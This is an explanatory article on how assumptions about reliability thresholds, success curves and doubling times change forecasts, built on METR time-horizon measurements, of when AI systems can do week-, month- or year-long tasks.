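# How assumptions about pace and reliability move forecasts of the share of work AI can do

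## What goes into a forecast of the work AI can do

Forecasts of the work AI can do estimate when AI systems will be able to do some share of human work, such as a tenth of what programmers do or half of all office tasks. They cover what the systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for that work. Many recent forecasts start from measurements of task length, the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. Forecasters who use the same measurements can still disagree by years because they make different assumptions, often without stating them.

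Suppose today's best system completes 8-hour tasks half the time, and two forecasters want to know when some system will manage 40-hour tasks, a week's work. The first counts a task as within reach once the AI succeeds half the time, and she expects the manageable length to double every 4 months. Going from 8 hours to 40 takes 2.3 doublings, so her answer is about nine months. The second requires success 99 times in 100 and expects a doubling every 7 months. By his standard, today's system may manage only tasks of about five minutes. Going from there to 40 hours takes nine doublings, so his answer is a little over five years. The first forecaster's answer would rise to sixteen months if she adopted only the slower pace, and to three years if she adopted only the stricter standard.

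People disagree about both the reliability AI needs and the pace of its progress. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a system which succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time is transformative for a researcher who checks the output and discards the failures, but a disaster where the output goes straight to a customer. It puts the success rate needed for unsupervised commercial use between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field. A forum post titled *METR Time Horizons* extrapolates one set of measurements in three ways: a doubling every 7 months, a doubling every 3.5 months, and a slowdown from doubling every 3.5 months to every 7 months by the end of 2026.

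A forecast built on such measurements goes through five steps.

1. Researchers give AI systems a set of tasks of known length and record how often the systems succeed. Where people rather than programs grade the output, as workers did in a large MIT study, the researchers also have to fix a quality threshold, meaning how good an output must be to count as a success.
2. They fit a success curve to the records: the probability that a given system completes a task, plotted against task length.
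3. The forecaster picks a reliability threshold, which is the success rate at which a task counts as within AI's reach, and reads off the curve the task length at which the system just meets it. That length is the system's time horizon.
4. The forecaster extends the trend in time horizons from past systems to future ones, at some assumed pace.
5. The forecaster converts the future time horizon into a share of a defined body of work. How one counts matters here. If a job consists of nine five-minute tasks and one that takes an hour, an AI that can do only the short ones has 90% of the tasks within reach but 43% of the working time.

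### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 170 tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a human about 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run thirty times faster on graphics chips takes 8 hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

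To get these times, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times as an agent, meaning a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and run commands. Programs scored the attempts. For tasks scored on a scale, the researchers counted any score below human performance as a failure.

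For each system Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. With natural logarithms it reads:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task length, and h and β are fitted for each system. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The size of β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

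The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the success probability divided by the failure probability. At 50% it is ln(0.5/0.5), or 0. At 80% it is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and at 99% it is ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60. Log-odds rise more than twice as much from 80% to 99% as from 50% to 80%, although the gap is fewer percentage points. With β at 1, tasks must be 4 times shorter than those a system completes at 50% for it to reach 80%, and 99 times shorter for it to reach 99%, which is how the second forecaster got from 8 hours to five minutes. Setting β to 1 if anything favors the AI, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

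The time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, though people misread it as how long an AI can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a human would. Success rates also differ between tasks of similar length, so an AI does not have an even chance on every task at its horizon. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent unreliability at that length therefore comes from differences between tasks.

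The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits the data on 228 tasks and 26 systems. In the new fit, difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to the assumed straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. This matters for forecasts that extend the trend as a straight line, because equal distances on METR's chart need not represent equal gains in ability.

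### The readings so far, and where the tasks run out

The table's value for GPT-2 comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the values for GPT-3.5 through GPT-5 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last three values come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, with 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Release | 50% time horizon |
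|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) |

The growth rate is more certain than the estimate for any single system. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the systems themselves had not changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move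 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at one doubling every 4 months would move a projected date by only about five months.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is also wide because the system solved several of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR needs both tasks a system can do and tasks it can't to place it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people 8 hours or less. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. A reading of 16 hours on those tasks shows little more than that a system is near or past the top of the scale.

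METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an enlarged set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that puts recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at tasks that take a human about a work week. That would be more than three times the Opus 4.6 reading. The figure comes second-hand from the press and relies on estimated human times for the longest tasks, so it is no more precise than "about a week".

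### From a horizon to actual work

None of these readings measures the share of work AI can do. METR gives three reasons why an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, the people it timed were new to each task, like a new hire or freelancer. On a sample of METR's own software issues, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Second, the tasks come almost entirely from software and AI research. Third, the tasks are less messy than most work, with clear instructions, answers that a program can check, and no need to interact with other people.

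Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because so few of the tasks involve scarce resources or penalise mistakes. The November results give him some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that calls for judgment, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Figures from real work suggest that he goes too far, though they also show how much the choice of tasks matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents completed research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success therefore falls with task length and improves over time, as it does on METR's tasks. But a success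 curve drawn through the October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far short of a work week. Length is also a poor guide to which tasks succeed. The agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same comparison at 80% reliability. It puts the task length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores would be 33 and 41 times longer. METR's use of newcomers, who were much slower than the maintainers, could explain a good part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

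### Ability and adoption

Adoption is the actual use of AI for work it is able to do, and it can lag well behind ability. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand control to AI. Heavy use also doesn't prove that a system is highly reliable. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September, while the agents were still failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. People who check the output can benefit from a system that the second forecaster would not count as able to do the work.

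### Extrapolations, forecasts and scenarios

Some published dates are extrapolations, and others are forecasts. An extrapolation extends a fitted trend and holds only if that trend continues. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that the 50% horizon would pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and they called this extrapolation naive. A forecast is a judgment about what will happen, ideally with probabilities. It may start from an extrapolation and then depart from it.

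*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a forecast made in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up, so she set her median forecast at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. If the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the best systems had reached the upper end of her range by November.

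A scenario is a path of AI progress worked out in detail, with or without a probability attached. The best known is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project. In its fast path, AI can by late 2026 complete software tasks that take people months. Naam finds that this overstates the length of real research tasks within AI's reach by more than a hundredfold. Part of that gap arises because the scenario measured task length on METR's scale, while Naam's comparison uses work inside companies. The gap shows how far events have departed from that path, but judging the AI Futures Project's forecasting also requires knowing how likely it thought the path was.

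## How a stricter success rate shortens the tasks within reach

A forecaster who raises the reliability threshold reads the same success curve at a higher point and gets a shorter time horizon. With METR's logistic curve, the size of the cut depends only on how steep the curve is. Let b be the log-odds of success that a system loses each time the task length doubles (in the earlier notation, β times the natural logarithm of 2). At its 50% horizon, H_50, a system has log-odds of zero, so on a task of length t its log-odds, written logit(p), are:

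logit(p) = −b × log2(t / H_50)

Solving for the length at which the success probability equals p gives the horizon at that reliability:

H_p = H_50 × 2^(−logit(p) / b)

One pair of horizons is enough to calculate b, the drop in the log-odds of success each time task length doubles. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly 5 times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of 5 is 2.32 doublings, and log-odds rise from 0 at 50% to 1.39 at 80%, so b is 1.39 / 2.32, or about 0.60. With that value, the 90% horizon (log-odds of 2.20) is 3.7 doublings below the 50% horizon, or 13 times shorter, and the 99% horizon (log-odds of 4.60) is 7.7 doublings below it, or 207 times shorter. A system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have one of 2 hours 24 minutes at 80%, 56 minutes at 90%, and three and a half minutes at 99%. If horizons double every 4 months, its 99% horizon would take about two and a half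 years to reach 12 hours.

A small error in b changes the factor much more when the required success rate is high. The range of 4 to 6 around that factor of 5 becomes 99 to 380 at a 99% success rate. When success hardly depends on task length, as in the MIT study that had workers grade the output, b is close to zero and the factor is too large to be much use.

### Why some systems show a factor of ten

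Individual systems can be far from the factor of five. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on the old task set as 4 hours 49 minutes. The matching 80% horizon was 27 minutes, almost 11 times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two figures are 11 hours 59 minutes and about 1 hour 10 minutes, a factor of ten. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, a factor of about five, or more if its true 50% horizon is well above 16 hours.

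The choice between a factor of five and a factor of ten matters a great deal at a 99% success rate. Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds with the ratio of 11 from its own curve, but 84 seconds with the factor of five.

There are good reasons to prefer the five. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) traces much of the variation to failures on easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve has a higher 50% horizon and a lower 80% horizon. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the changed data showed strictly better performance. Until March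 2026, METR's software also mistakenly included a penalty that flattened the curves further, and the Opus 4.5 pair dates from before the correction.

METR then tried giving all systems the same slope. This version predicted success on held-out tasks better than any of the alternatives, which suggests that much of the difference in slope between systems is noise. With the shared slope and a correction for errors in the human timings, Opus 4.6's time horizon is 7 hours 51 minutes at the lower success rate and 1 hour 30 minutes at the stricter one, a ratio of 5.2. A forecaster who needs one conversion factor should therefore use about five, even for a system whose own curve gives ten.

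### How the answer depends on the curve

The conversion to 99% extends a curve well beyond the range where the data pin it down, and other curves give other answers. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI runs the same risk of failing for every minute of task length. An AI that completes one-hour tasks half the time would then complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time, since it has to get through two such hours in a row. The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

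p = 2^(−t / H_50), and so H_p = H_50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

At a 99% success rate, this curve gives a horizon 69 times shorter than at 50%, compared with 207 times shorter on the logistic curve. Ord expects the first curve because a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them can make the whole task fail. If he is right, current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

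Hamilton (2026) let the risk change as the task goes on, using the Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times:

p = 2^(−(t / H_50)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. The risk falls as the task gets longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI system he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading systems and about 0.37 for humans.

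For each curve, the table shows how many times shorter tasks must be than at a 50% success rate, with the number of doublings in brackets. The Weibull column uses a k of 0.70, which makes its 80% horizon 5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, as with the logistic curve.

| Reliability threshold | Constant risk | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 (1.6) | 5 (2.3) | 5 (2.3) |
| 90% | 6.6 (2.7) | 13 (3.7) | 15 (3.9) |
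| 95% | 14 (3.8) | 31 (4.9) | 40 (5.3) |
| 99% | 69 (6.1) | 207 (7.7) | 408 (8.7) |
| 99.9% | 693 (9.4) | about 3,000 (11.6) | about 10,800 (13.4) |

The columns diverge because, when failures are already rare, shortening a task reduces the failure rate by a different amount in each. Halving the task's length divides the failure rate by 2 under constant risk, by about 1.8 on the logistic curve and by about 1.6 on the Weibull curve. The more slowly the failure rate falls, the shorter tasks must be to meet a stricter success rate. For a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the 99% horizon would be 10 minutes under constant risk, three and a half minutes on the logistic curve and less than two minutes on the Weibull curve.

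### Which curve fits best

Ord compared constant risk with the logistic curve by eye and judged that they fitted METR's data about equally well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, constant risk predicted an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio was a quarter. Later systems have been further from the prediction. After Hamilton's results, Ord replaced the constant rate with the Weibull curve in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

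The logistic and Weibull curves are much harder to tell apart. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted seven systems better than the other did, and an analysis of all the systems together slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information is. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing them at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

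METR compared a wider set of curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared-slope logistic curve predicted best. The Weibull, the ordinary logistic and a logistic with a ceiling of 99.5% did about equally well. The ceiling is meant to allow for a small chance of failure on even trivial tasks. If the curve with the ceiling is right, no task is short enough for 99.9% reliability, so the bottom row of the table has no meaning.

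Fithian's refit, which lets difficulty rise unevenly with task length, has since outperformed the shared-slope curve on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy used, including those for the 50% and 80% horizons. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the refit makes less difference for the current leading systems.

Estimates differ on how much the choice between logistic and Weibull curves matters at 99%. Ord puts the Weibull curve's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one. In the table the gap is only a factor of two, because both curves pass through the same point at 80%. METR's fits for Opus 4.6 are closer to the table. After the correction for timing errors, the logistic curve gives 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, and the Weibull gives 6 hours 49 minutes and 1 hour 14 minutes. Extended to 99%, the logistic curve gives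 71 seconds and the Weibull 41 seconds. Ord's twentyfold gap looks too large for that system, though no measurement at 99% supports either number.

### Does the risk fall as an agent works?

Hamilton and Ord interpret a k below 1 to mean that agents that get through the early part of a task become less likely to fail later. The curve alone can't show this, because equally long tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a high risk of failure per minute and half a low one, and that the risk never changes within a task. Most failures on short tasks come from the riskier half. As tasks get longer, the AI eventually fails nearly all of that half, so the remaining successes come from the safer half and decline slowly. The overall curve then looks as though risk fell with time. Ord had noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

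In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that any logistic success curve with β of 1 or less could arise from such a mixture. In a simulation where the risk was constant within every task, the fitted Weibull curve had a k of 0.53.

Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the risk of failure stays constant as an agent works. If it does, succeeding twice on a task is as likely as succeeding once on a similar task of twice the length. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the runs are independent and the mixture is the same at all lengths. The curve for two successes should then sit one doubling of task length to the left of the curve for one. If risk fell as the agent worked, the gap would be at least one doubling.

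Zhao measured the gap on METR's records and found that it was not clearly more than one doubling for any system. For the five most capable systems in the older data, it was clearly less. That could mean that errors compound, or that tasks get harder for an AI faster than they get longer for a human. In the newer data, the finding that the gap is less than one doubling depends on how METR obtained the human times, and it disappears for tasks that people were actually timed on. The evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task is therefore weak, but the evidence that they become more likely to fail isn't firm either.

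### Reliable on which tasks?

Differences in difficulty also make "80% reliable" ambiguous. It can mean that the AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random from tasks of that length. Both meanings give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% the second gives a shorter one, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it.

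Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon with a model from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty. The horizon was 21 minutes on an average task and 0.8 minutes on a random one, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long for practical purposes.

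Two METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, since they fit it to every task of a given length. Moss accepted that METR's method does not measure the average task, but he doubted that it measures a randomly chosen one either. Alex Barry, one of the two researchers, had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people for differences in difficulty, since researchers had only guessed the length of many tasks. Moss is right that a random task matters for most forecasts, but the tenfold correction is probably too large.

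Repeated runs show how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Fithian found that an AI's runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if tasks of the same length were equally hard and each run was independent. Zhao cites a related finding by Merlet Echavarría that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If equally long tasks were equally hard, a 50% chance of four successes in a row would require 84% reliability on each run, and the factor would be about 7 on the table's logistic curve.

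A company that gives an AI the same types of task every week could therefore find out which ones the AI handles, and might see reliability on those well above the curve's value for tasks of that length. But the benchmark evidence comes from exact repeats of a task, and weekly reports or bug fixes are never identical.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. A system with a true success rate of exactly 99% would complete 300 tasks without a failure about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score on 300 tasks is only just enough to show that a system's success rate is above 99%. METR's set has 228 tasks in total. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of them were between one and four hours long, the range that the best systems had reached in 2025.

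Measuring a 99% horizon would also require nearly flawless tasks. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, METR's Rein explains that errors in a benchmark can keep AI systems from scoring 100%. If 2% of the tasks are broken or wrongly scored, a perfect system scores 98%. By METR's reasoning, every system would then have a measured 99% horizon of zero. The same faults would barely affect a 50% horizon.

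More tasks of the present type would not be enough because, as the conversion above shows, even a system with a 12-hour horizon may reach 99% only on tasks of a few minutes. METR notes that such short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times for them are harder to get.

The existing curve can't replace a measurement either, because it has only two adjustable parameters, h and β, and can't fit high success rates separately from low ones. A system that gets better at tasks it completes 20% of the time can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve. Kwa and colleagues said they couldn't confidently measure even the 95% horizon.

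### The dispute over the 50% bar

METR reports 50% horizons mainly because they are the easiest to estimate well. Around 50%, an AI produces many successes and many failures, and the rival curves agree most closely. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable curves METR tried gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. At 99%, the horizons from the three curves in the table differ by a factor of 6.

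The choice of success rate also seems to make little difference to the measured pace. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days, a gap well within the margin of error. If the slope of the success curve stays the same as systems improve, a stricter threshold delays every date by the same number of doublings without changing the doubling time. METR expects this to hold at higher success rates too, but nobody has been able to check.

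The advantage of using a 50% success rate has shrunk for the newest systems, because their 50% horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks tested, while their 80% horizons are further within the tested range. Correcting for errors in the human completion times cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% but raises its 80% horizon by only 9%. METR's results page shows both horizons, and forecasters would benefit from using both.

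Marcus objects to how the number is interpreted, since succeeding half the time is far from working dependably. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why people still wrote their own emails when the best AI had a horizon of about an hour, longer than most emails take to write. Part of his explanation was that real tasks often need success rates of 95% or more, and that at 99% the one-hour horizon would drop below a minute. He also blamed missing context, such as knowledge of earlier conversations and the sender's preferences, which a stricter threshold doesn't account for.

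People fail too. The professionals METR timed succeeded on only about half of the one-hour tasks. Ho doubts that this excuses AI failures, because many of the professionals lacked the right expertise or gave up out of boredom, and the way METR paid them rewarded giving up early. His objection is reasonable, but if human success rates on these tasks are hard to interpret, nobody knows how far below a competent employee an AI with a 50% success rate is, and 99% may be more than most employers get from their staff.

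METR's *Time horizon limitations* warns that people cannot simply hand an AI every task shorter than its 50% horizon, and that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Marcus and METR therefore disagree less than it may seem. The 50% horizon is a sound basis for estimating the pace of progress, but it doesn't describe well what an AI can do unsupervised.

### When people can check and retry

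What success rate does real work need, then? It depends first on what checking costs. Suppose a person takes T minutes to do a task and c minutes to check an AI's attempt, and does the task herself whenever the attempt fails. On average she spends c + (1 − p) × T minutes per task. That is less than T whenever:

p > c / T

Kwa and colleagues had AI systems attempt real issues from METR's own software. The staff who maintained the code took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each attempt, and every issue was quicker to score than to fix. At that average, an AI would save time on a 20-minute issue if it succeeded more than 18% of the time, so a 50% bar is too strict for longer work of this type. On a 5-minute issue, it would have to succeed 70% of the time, or somewhat less, since easier issues were quicker to score.

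The formula leaves out the cost of running the AI and the time spent writing instructions and waiting for results. It also assumes a competent checker. When two maintainers scored the same work, their scores correlated at around 90%. The figure for outside contractors was 50% to 60%, and they took more than twice as long.

Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, seven attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time, and a quick check would identify it. But GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even unlimited retries would have raised its success rate there to only about two thirds.

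Even where retries work, they get expensive on long tasks. *Agent economics* combines Ord's constant-risk model with the price of running AI. For a task of length t, an AI with a 50% horizon of H_50 needs 2^(t / H_50) attempts on average to succeed once, so the cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of human labor grows in proportion to it. At five times the horizon, the AI needs 32 attempts, and at ten times it needs 1,024. If one attempt costs a hundredth of what a human would, the AI is cheaper up to 6.6 times its horizon. Making each attempt ten times cheaper extends that limit only to about 10 times the horizon. On this model, better reliability matters much more than lower prices. The logistic curve implies only about 8 attempts at ten times the horizon, but this assumes that the AI has some chance on every task, and in the repeated runs it often had none.

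Checking the work in stages can avoid much of this repetition. If the risk of failure is constant, an AI attempting a task four times as long as its 50% horizon succeeds once in 16 tries on average, so it does 64 horizons' worth of work per success. If a person can check each quarter and have only failed quarters redone, each quarter takes two tries on average, and the total is 8 horizons' worth. It is unclear how often work divides this neatly. METR chooses tasks that people can't trivially split into independent pieces, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

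A related idea is to hand unfinished work to a fresh agent. *On economics of A(S)I agents* points out that if the failure rate falls during a task, each new agent starts again at the high initial rate. Given Zhao's results, this drawback is a reason to test handovers before relying on them, but hardly a reason to rule them out.

### When errors are costly or hidden

When nobody checks the output, the required success rate depends on how much a mistake costs. If a success is worth V and a failure costs L, using the AI is worthwhile only when its success rate p exceeds L / (V + L). The required rate is 50% if a failure costs as much as a success is worth, and 99% if it costs 99 times as much.

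Checking lowers the bar only as far as the checker catches the errors. If the checker accepts all correct work and catches a share d of the failures, the share of accepted work that is wrong is:

(1 − p)(1 − d) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

| AI success rate | Checker catches 50% of failures | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% wrong | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% wrong | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 95% | 2.6% wrong | 0.5% | 0.05% |

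An AI that succeeds half the time can deliver work that is 99% correct if a checker misses only one failure in a hundred. Thorough automatic tests may come close to that for software. Checks on legal advice or a medical summary often won't, because finding a subtle error can take almost as long as redoing the work. The AI itself then has to be reliable, and METR gives its figure of 98% or more for this sort of work, which is critical and hard to verify. By the logistic conversion, the tasks an AI can do at 98% reliability are about 90 times shorter than those it can do at 50%. A system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would be limited to tasks of about eight minutes at 98%.

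Longer horizons may also make checking harder. METR expects that an AI which needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. A forecaster who counts checked work at a 50% threshold should therefore ask whether c grows with T. If checking a week-long project takes two days of a five-day week, the AI must succeed more than 40% of the time to save any labor, compared with 18% for the 20-minute software issue.

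## How the rate of progress is estimated and turned into a date

A forecaster who has chosen a reliability threshold, knows the current time horizon and assumes a steady pace needs only one formula to get a date. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(W / D) in W months. Setting that factor equal to the growth still needed and solving for W gives the waiting time:

W = D × log2(required horizon / current horizon)

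Both horizons must refer to the same success rate. The table starts from 12 hours, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, and uses three doubling times that METR published in January 2026. The doubling times differ only in how far back their data go.

| Task length | Doublings needed | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 5 months | 7 months | 11 months |
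| Work month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 11 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 22 months | 32 months | 48 months |

The choice of doubling time shifts the forecast date for AI doing week-long work tasks by six months, and the date for year-long tasks by more than two years, because any error in the doubling time is added again with each doubling.

An error in the starting level moves every date by the same amount. If the true horizon is 6 hours rather than 12, each target is one doubling further away, whether that target is a week-long task or a year-long one. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which moves dates by almost two years if horizons double every 7 months, or by 13 months if they double every 4. This is why Moss, who argued in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, expected the correction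 to delay forecasts by no more than about a year.

Kwa and colleagues compare errors in the starting horizon with errors in the doubling time, using an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, a one-month horizon is eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving the starting horizon alone would delay it by 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time alone would delay it by 4.8 years.

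### Fitting a doubling time

One can calculate a doubling time from any two systems, but the result depends heavily on which two one picks. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024, so the horizon doubled 3.3 times in 21 months, or once every 6.3 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled 4.2 times in 14 months, or once every 3.4 months.

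METR plots the logarithm of every frontier system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by least squares. If the line rises by s doublings a year, the doubling time is 365 / s days. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, which means that horizons grew 3.4-fold a year. Small differences in doubling time make large differences in annual growth. Horizons would grow 6.9-fold a year with a doubling time of 131 days, and 17-fold with one of 89 days.

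A straight line on this scale assumes exponential growth. The line explained at least 96% of the variation in the first paper's data, while linear and hyperbolic growth fitted poorly. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny changes in the data could move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. Kwa and colleagues thought a more flexible curve would mostly fit noise, because they had only 12 frontier systems.

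The 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, comes from redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The interval is fairly narrow because a draw with many easy tasks raises the horizons of all systems together, which moves the line up without changing its slope much.

### Which systems and which tasks

METR's January 2026 table shows how the doubling time, in days, changes with the first year included and the set of tasks. The 95% intervals are in brackets where METR gave them.

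| Systems released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Later starts give faster growth in both columns. Kwa and colleagues had already seen signs of this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An earlier version of the paper put growth in 2023 to 2025 within 11% of the long-run rate. In the later version, which added OpenAI's o3, growth was about 20% faster, with a doubling time of 172 days, though the difference was still within the margin of error. With 2024 systems alone, they got a doubling time of 143 days on all tasks and about three months without the shortest ones, but a fit to so few systems can change a lot when one is added.

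METR's first attempt at a trend covered only two years and had very wide error bars. Partly for this reason, its researchers wrote tasks lasting from one to 30 seconds so that they could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These three systems provide the early data points in the long series. A forecaster who includes them gets a steadier trend line but has to assume that progress from 2-second to 30-second tasks helps predict progress from days-long to weeks-long ones.

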